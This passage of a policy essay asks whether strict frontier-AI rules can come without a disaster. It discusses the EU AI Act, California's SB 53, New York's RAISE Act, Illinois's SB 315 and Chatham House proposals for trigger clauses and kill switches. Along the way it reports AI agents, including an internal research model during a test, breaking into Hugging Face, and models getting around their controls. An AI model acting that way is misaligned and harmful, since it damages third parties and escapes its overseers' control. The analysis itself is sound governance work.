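Governments and companies can also learn from exercises. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes emergencies the institute simulated in April and June 2025, in which a leading developer was losing control of an AI system. The exercises showed that arrangements for monitoring and response lagged well behind what current models could do. This warning came more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, but it had less force than a real event because participants in an exercise know the crisis is invented.

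METR's report on Anthropic is another warning that came without harm to anyone, and it did change some minds. Zvi writes that many readers now expect faster progress, and that even METR's team had not anticipated so much acceleration. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

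Competitors rarely have that kind of trust. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analyses two rival AI developers that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A warning from a rival can look like a trick to make the other side slow down. In the model, both developers fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a threshold of risk for taking action, and even compelling evidence does not lead them to act together. Sharing only the most alarming evidence can make matters worse by reducing trust in everything else.

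In this model, a warning is most credible when the rival can nearly verify the evidence itself. A government in a race with another country could be just as suspicious of a warning from a foreign developer, or even from a domestic company that wants rules its smaller competitors cannot afford. A test that a second laboratory can repeat would therefore be more persuasive than a redacted report, even if both reached the same conclusion.

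## Can strict AI rules come without a disaster, or be made ready for one?

If governments adopted strict AI rules before anyone was hurt, it would matter much less whether a survivable incident came before a catastrophe. Governments acted early against ozone depletion when they signed the Montreal Protocol. The European Union (EU) and three American states had also passed laws for developers of the most capable AI models before the public knew about any of the 2026 break-ins.

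### Four laws without a disaster

The EU's AI Act began as part of Ursula von der Leyen's political programme. She promised AI legislation in 2019, while seeking to lead the European Commission, and the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The first version mostly concerned particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Lawmakers greatly expanded the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a successful product did more to change the text than any accident. The Act became law in 2024. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's power to restrict or recall such models was due to start a year later.

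California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice and signed SB 53 in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), cites the experts' report and legislative hearings as reasons for the law. It lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible dangers, but names no disaster that had already happened. Congress had recently failed to block state AI laws, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), so California was still free to act.

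New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 on 29 May 2026, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The Springfield Business Journal quotes him blaming Congress and the president for not passing a similar law. The bill's sponsor in the state House, Daniel Didech, said at the signing that governments had built safeguards in response to cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. Many of those safeguards, however, came only after people had died.

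| Law | What prompted it | Highest step on the ladder | When the main duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's programme, then the spread of ChatGPT | 5 | August 2025 for general-purpose models, December 2027 or later for many high-risk systems |
| California's SB 53 | An expert report after the veto of SB 1047 | 3 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Concern about catastrophic risk and patchy voluntary disclosure | 3 | 1 January 2027 |
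| Illinois's SB 315 | The lack of a federal law | 4 | 1 January 2027 for incident reports, 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |

The three state laws are not independent cases. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York then rewrote its law to match California's, and Illinois borrowed heavily from both. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53 as well, the other two might have looked very different or failed.

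### Are the state laws more than disclosure?

All four laws count as regulatory upgrades because a binding duty to disclose is enough. But the state laws mostly require companies to publish and report. SB 53 puts its main duties on companies that have over $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it handles ten subjects, from testing for dangerous abilities to protecting its models from theft. But the company writes the framework itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

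California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The law made the practice compulsory and more consistent, and added a penalty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company in this group.

Illinois added an outside check by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and let the auditor see unredacted documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework, so a developer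 with a weak framework could pass.

New York came closest to a strict rule. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law dropped this ban. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. New York did create an office to enforce the law, and large developers must cover its costs.

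In the American states, modest duties became law without a disaster, but SB 1047 and New York's ban did not. Disasters have not reliably produced the strictest rules either. Kefauver's patent proposal and California's stricter chatbot bill both failed even after people had been harmed. Legislators tend to drop the provisions that would cost companies most, whether or not there has been a disaster.

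The EU's law is the best evidence that strict AI rules don't require a disaster, because it is binding and includes a power to take a model off the market. But support for strict rules has weakened even in the EU. Wilkinson and colleagues describe it as retreating from safety towards competitiveness, partly because of pressure from industry and fear of American retaliation. It is less certain that strict rules could pass without a disaster in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

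### Would leaders act to save themselves?

Some people who want AI development stopped argued in August 2026 that no warning shot is needed. They think comparisons with past disasters are misleading because an AI catastrophe could kill politicians too. A politician in 1937 could ignore untested medicines at little personal risk, and might even have preferred to wait until the public demanded a law. If politicians understood this difference, the argument goes, they would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power.

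People who think strict AI rules could come without a disaster mainly compare AI to nuclear weapons. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, although they could not agree on the details. Supporters of this argument also think that public concern about AI was already growing quickly in 2026, and that job losses or limited incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in could increase it further.

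The nuclear history supports only half of this argument. Leaders did understand the danger in advance, but the American government raced to build the bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first. After the war, the disagreement over details was serious enough to prevent disarmament. The hotline between Moscow and Washington, one of the more practical safeguards, came only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the two countries close to war. Leaders who believed that AI could decide a war might likewise speed up its development.

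A reply at the time questioned whether leaders would come to believe in the danger. The critic argued that most people hold many of their beliefs for emotional reasons, and change them after a visceral experience but rarely because of history or an abstract prediction. The critic did not think a real disaster was necessary, because detailed written scenarios, films or even a video game might make the danger feel vivid enough to change people's minds.

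Such scenarios take few resources and are worth trying, though people will always know they are fiction. National interest is also part of the political obstacle, since some leaders may accept that the risk exists and still expect their country to lose more by slowing down than by continuing.

### What governments can prepare

If strict rules are impossible for now, governments can still prepare them. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House make the fullest proposal for doing so. They call it "explicitly second-best" because they would prefer countries to agree on rules before a crisis. They think a crisis will probably produce some rules, and that the quality of those rules will depend on work done earlier.

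Wilkinson and colleagues first recommend drafting treaties in advance, so that governments do not have to negotiate from nothing in an emergency. A full draft of an agreement on hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate, existed years before governments were ready to agree. They adopted it in 2016 as the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. The proposed AI treaty would have a fixed core, which sets out its scope and main obligations, and separate modules for different kinds of crisis. A government could then use the module on biological weapons without having to settle the rules on military AI. The treaty would also rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible.

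A prepared draft saves time, but it may address a different danger from the one that arrives, as Kefauver's efficacy requirement did in 1962. Modules reduce this problem but don't remove it. Whoever writes the draft also gains a lot of influence. The Chatham House paper notes that after the 2008 crisis, wealthier governments largely imposed new financial rules on poorer countries, which had little say in them even though the crisis had hurt them.

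A standing investigation body would deal with uncertain attribution. Chatham House proposes giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis, more money, and rapid-response teams that can work across borders. These institutes now mostly study and test models under voluntary agreements with developers. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to blame that company, so investigators would need a legal right to the evidence.

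Even good investigators cannot make a government act on their recommendations. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, spent nearly four decades recommending systems that automatically stop trains before a collision. Congress required them in October 2008, about a month after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people. The board's work meant that a remedy was ready, but it took a disaster for Congress to require it.

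Emergency powers to suspend a model would limit harm while legislators debated. Two of the bills introduced in Congress in July 2026 would grant such powers. These powers work only if a model has a usable off switch, so Chatham House asks developers to build two kinds of control. A "circuit breaker" interrupts a model when it starts to produce a particular kind of dangerous output, such as help with a chemical weapon. A "kill switch" shuts down or pauses the whole system. Neither control would work on copies that other people had already downloaded.

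Governments could abuse contingency powers. The Commerce Department did not publish its June order against Anthropic, and a less scrupulous government could use similar secrecy to punish a company that had criticised it. Chatham House therefore wants these powers to come with judicial limits and strict transparency. Even a suspension ordered in good faith could do harm, because hospitals or banks might depend on the model.

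Review and expiry dates are meant to correct rules that turn out badly. Starting in 2028, New York's new office must publish a yearly report with any recommended changes to the law, and the Illinois emergency management agency must do the same from 2029. Neither law expires, which seems the better choice for a lasting safety duty, since the debate over sunset clauses in finance showed that a vote on renewal may come when the public has stopped paying attention. An emergency order, by contrast, should end within weeks unless officials can justify it again, because the main danger is that they will keep a temporary power for too long.

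### A trigger clause after a hospital outage

Wilkinson and colleagues also want contingency powers to start automatically when an event meets preset conditions. Bank regulation already has a similar trigger. International regulators score the largest banks on their importance to the financial system, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. A trigger like this addresses hesitation, since officials in a crisis would not first have to argue about whether they were allowed to act.

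The following example of how such a clause might work is invented, since Chatham House does not provide one. Suppose the law sets two conditions: an essential service must have failed at three or more hospitals for at least six hours, and the national AI safety institute must have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI agent contributed.

1. Hour 0: An agent that maintains software for a group of hospitals tries to fix a security fault and locks the staff out of patient records. Four hospitals start sending ambulances elsewhere.
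2. Hour 6: The hospitals have reported the outage, which now satisfies the first condition.
3. Hour 10: The institute's duty team finds that the commands came from the agent's account. The director signs and publishes a short finding, which satisfies the second condition. Nobody has to know yet whether the model, the hospitals' settings or an outside attacker was at fault.
4. Hour 12: The first powers start. The developer and the hospitals must preserve their records and hand over the relevant ones within a day, and the developer must identify every other hospital that uses the agent.
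5. Day 2: The institute learns that 60 more hospitals use the agent, and it reproduces the fault on a test system. The health minister orders that the agent may not change any hospital's live systems without a person's approval. The agent can continue with other tasks, because switching it off everywhere might cause more outages.
6. Day 5: A judge hears the developer's objections and decides whether the order can stand. It ends after 30 days unless the minister presents new evidence.
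7. Day 30: Investigators publish their first findings. The minister must put a previously drafted bill on AI agents in essential services before parliament, which can amend or reject it.

Chatham House recommends giving governments both the power to request data, used in step 4, and the power to impose a temporary restriction, used in step 5. It also recommends that the government alert other countries, since some of their hospitals might be running the same agent. Faster central advice would have helped in the 2017 WannaCry attack, when some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because the advice had not reached them early enough.

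The hardest part is choosing how much evidence the trigger should require. Suppose a country's hospitals have 500 large outages a year, and AI agents contribute to five of them. If an outage alone were enough, 99% of activations would be mistakes. Suppose instead that the institute first runs a quick check, which identifies four of the five and gives a false positive in 1% of the other 495, or about five cases. Roughly five of the nine activations would still be mistaken. That error rate is acceptable for an order to preserve records, which is a small burden, but not for a restriction on a product that hospitals need, so the restriction in the example takes effect only after the institute has reproduced the fault.

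A trigger can also be too hard to meet. Under the three state laws, a loss of control counts only once it has killed or injured someone. If the hospital clause used the same test, doctors might need months to establish whether a diverted ambulance had made a patient worse, and the powers would start long after the emergency.

A trigger clause also has to become law before the crisis, so it does not avoid the political fight. Companies might resist it less than an immediate duty, because it would require nothing of them at first. But they would have good reason to lobby for a high threshold for triggering it, and few voters would notice if they got one.

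### Planning as an excuse, and rules that come too early

Preparing for a crisis can become a reason to do nothing until one happens. A minister with a drafted treaty can claim to have taken the risk seriously, and companies can say that new duties should wait for the trigger. The Chatham House paper unintentionally shows how tempting this is. It presents early drafting as attractive partly because the lack of urgency "alleviates the need for immediate resource allocation", and because governments can show their commitment while putting off the hardest questions. A plan made under those conditions could sit unused for years.

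The danger is smaller when preparation requires governments to spend money or impose rules now. Hiring investigators, making companies keep records and requiring a working off switch would all be useful even if the crisis never came. The paper does ask governments to pay for stronger safety institutes. If a government drafts a treaty but gives its institute no new staff or powers, its preparation is mostly public relations.

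The opposite worry is that rules written before a serious incident will lock in the wrong requirements. Hochul raised a version of this worry when she signed the RAISE Act, objecting in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A vague ban on "unreasonable risk" would have left developers guessing which models they could release.

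The events of 2026 give this worry some support. New York's original ban applied to deploying a model, so it would probably not have covered the internal research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face during a test. The three states' definition of a critical safety incident probably also excludes the break-ins.

But the same early laws anticipated part of the problem. All three require large developers to plan for the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its controls. They also require developers to submit confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. California's version of these duties was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it did not prevent the attack, though it did address the right kind of risk.

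Legislators can correct an early mistake in a law if someone is responsible for looking for it. California has assigned only part of that job. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which the break-ins showed to be too narrow.
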